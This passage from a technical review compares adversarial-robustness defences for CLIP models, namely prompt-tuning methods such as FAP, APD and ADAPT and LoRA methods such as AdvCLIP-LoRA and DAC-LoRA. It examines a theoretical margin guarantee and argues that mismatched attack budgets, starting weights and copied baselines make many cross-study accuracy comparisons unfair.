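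Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new classes. They assume that the embedding space splits into a semantic part and a shortcut part, and that the hand-written class embeddings lie entirely in the semantic part. Suppose those embeddings classify a perturbed image correctly by a margin of at least m. The target prompt then also classifies it correctly if

m > 2a + 2Bb

Here a is the largest distance between a trained class embedding and its hand-written version, b is the largest shortcut component of any trained class embedding, and B is a limit on the image's shortcut component.

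The guarantee covers only images that the hand-written descriptions already classify correctly under attack, so it doesn't ensure any improvement over the starting model. For TeCoA on new classes, at most 16.14% of images on average meet this condition. This fits the measurements, in which ADAPT recovers most of what APT loses on new classes, but its text prompts end up about half a point below TeCoA.

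### Which protocols match

The table gives the settings used for the main results, including step sizes where known. In a step size, ε is the budget in the same row.

| Study | Starting weights | Shots | Training ε | Training steps | Test ε | Test steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAP | Standard ViT-B/32 | 1 to 16 | 1/255 | 2 of ε | 1/255 | 100 |
| APD | Standard ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | 16 | 1/255 | 2 of ε | 1/255 | 100 of ε |
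| ADAPT | TeCoA ViT-B/32 | 1, 4, 16 | 1/255 or 4/255 | 3 of 2ε/3 | Same as training | 100 of ε/4 |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, first version | Standard ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 | 1, 4, 16 | 1/255 or 10/255 | τ updates at rate 0.05/‖δ‖ | 1/255 or 2/255 | 2 or 20 |
| DAC-LoRA | Standard ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 | 4, 16 | 2/255 or 8/255 | Rising during training | 2/255 or 8/255 | 20 |

APT has no row because its results here come from the APD and ADAPT studies and follow their settings. The FAP reruns also come from those studies and follow their settings, so "FAP with 16 shots" can refer to models trained from different starting weights and with different budgets and prompt lengths.

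The comparisons within the FAP, APD and ADAPT studies are the fairest, because each study ran its competing methods with the same starting weights and test attack. The APD study adapted standard CLIP and used a test budget of 1/255, while the ADAPT results above are for a robust encoder at 4/255, so we can't tell which method is better by comparing APD's 48.38% with ADAPT's 27.48%.

The table below puts prompt and LoRA results side by side to show how misleading such a comparison can be, since no two rows allow a fair one. All results use ViT-B/16, but the prompt columns are for PGD-100 at 1/255 and the LoRA columns are for PGD-20 at a nominal 2/255. CLIP-LoRA uses 4 shots and the other methods use 16.

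| Dataset | APT-T (text prompts) | CLIP-LoRA (undefended) | APD | DAC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 23.8 | 29.19 | 80.1 | 80.00 |
| DTD | 6.4 | 6.68 | 44.7 | 41.78 |
| Oxford Pets | 2.7 | 10.08 | 56.5 | 53.45 |
| UCF101 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 50.1 | 47.29 |

DAC-LoRA comes within about three points of APD on every dataset while facing twice the budget, but this may not make it the stronger defense, because the two attacks may not be equally effective for their stated budgets. Undefended CLIP-LoRA also keeps more accuracy at twice the budget than APT-T, whose image encoder is standard CLIP's. If the attacks were equally effective for their budgets, CLIP-LoRA would be expected to keep less.

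This comparison strengthens the suspicion that the LoRA tests were weaker than their settings imply. Unlike the earlier comparison with zero-shot CLIP, it involves only one architecture. It isn't proof, because clean LoRA training may have widened some margins. Running one attack implementation on undefended CLIP, APD and DAC-LoRA would show whether the near tie in the last two columns reflects similar robustness.

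### AdvCLIP-LoRA's comparison with prompt tuning

For their first version, Ghiasvand and colleagues copied prompt-tuning figures for APT, FAP and other adversarial methods, with 16 shots and ViT-B/32 on eight datasets. They also copied the results for ordinary adaptation methods from Zanella and Ben Ayed, and reran none of these baselines. They left direct comparisons out of the main experiments on the grounds that prompt tuning is conceptually independent of LoRA. The two could be combined, but a user who has to choose one still needs to know which works better.

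The AdvCLIP-LoRA paper argues that robust prompt methods sometimes have lower clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) than zero-shot CLIP, and that AdvCLIP-LoRA consistently outperforms them. The first claim is right for ImageNet, where Zhou and colleagues report 52.53% clean accuracy for 16-shot FAP on ViT-B/32 and 62.10% for zero-shot CLIP. AdvCLIP-LoRA with τ = 10 has 66.06% with the same architecture and number of shots. Averaged over all 11 datasets, however, 16-shot FAP has higher clean accuracy than zero-shot CLIP, at 65.32% compared with 61.91%.

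Copying clean accuracy figures is less risky than copying robust accuracy figures because clean accuracy doesn't depend on the test attack, though it still depends on the training attack and the starting weights. A method trained with a small perturbation budget loses less clean accuracy, while one initialized from TeCoA starts with clean accuracy well below that of zero-shot CLIP. A 13.5-point lead over FAP on ImageNet is large enough to take seriously, but it could reflect weaker adversarial training as well as a better choice of parameters.

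High clean accuracy also isn't enough to show that a defence is better, because undefended CLIP-LoRA has it too. Comparing defences also requires their robust accuracy under the same attack. The September 2025 revision matches the number of test steps, but its claim that LoRA beats prompt tuning would also require baselines with the same starting weights, training budget and attack code. Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison can't test that claim because it includes no LoRA method.
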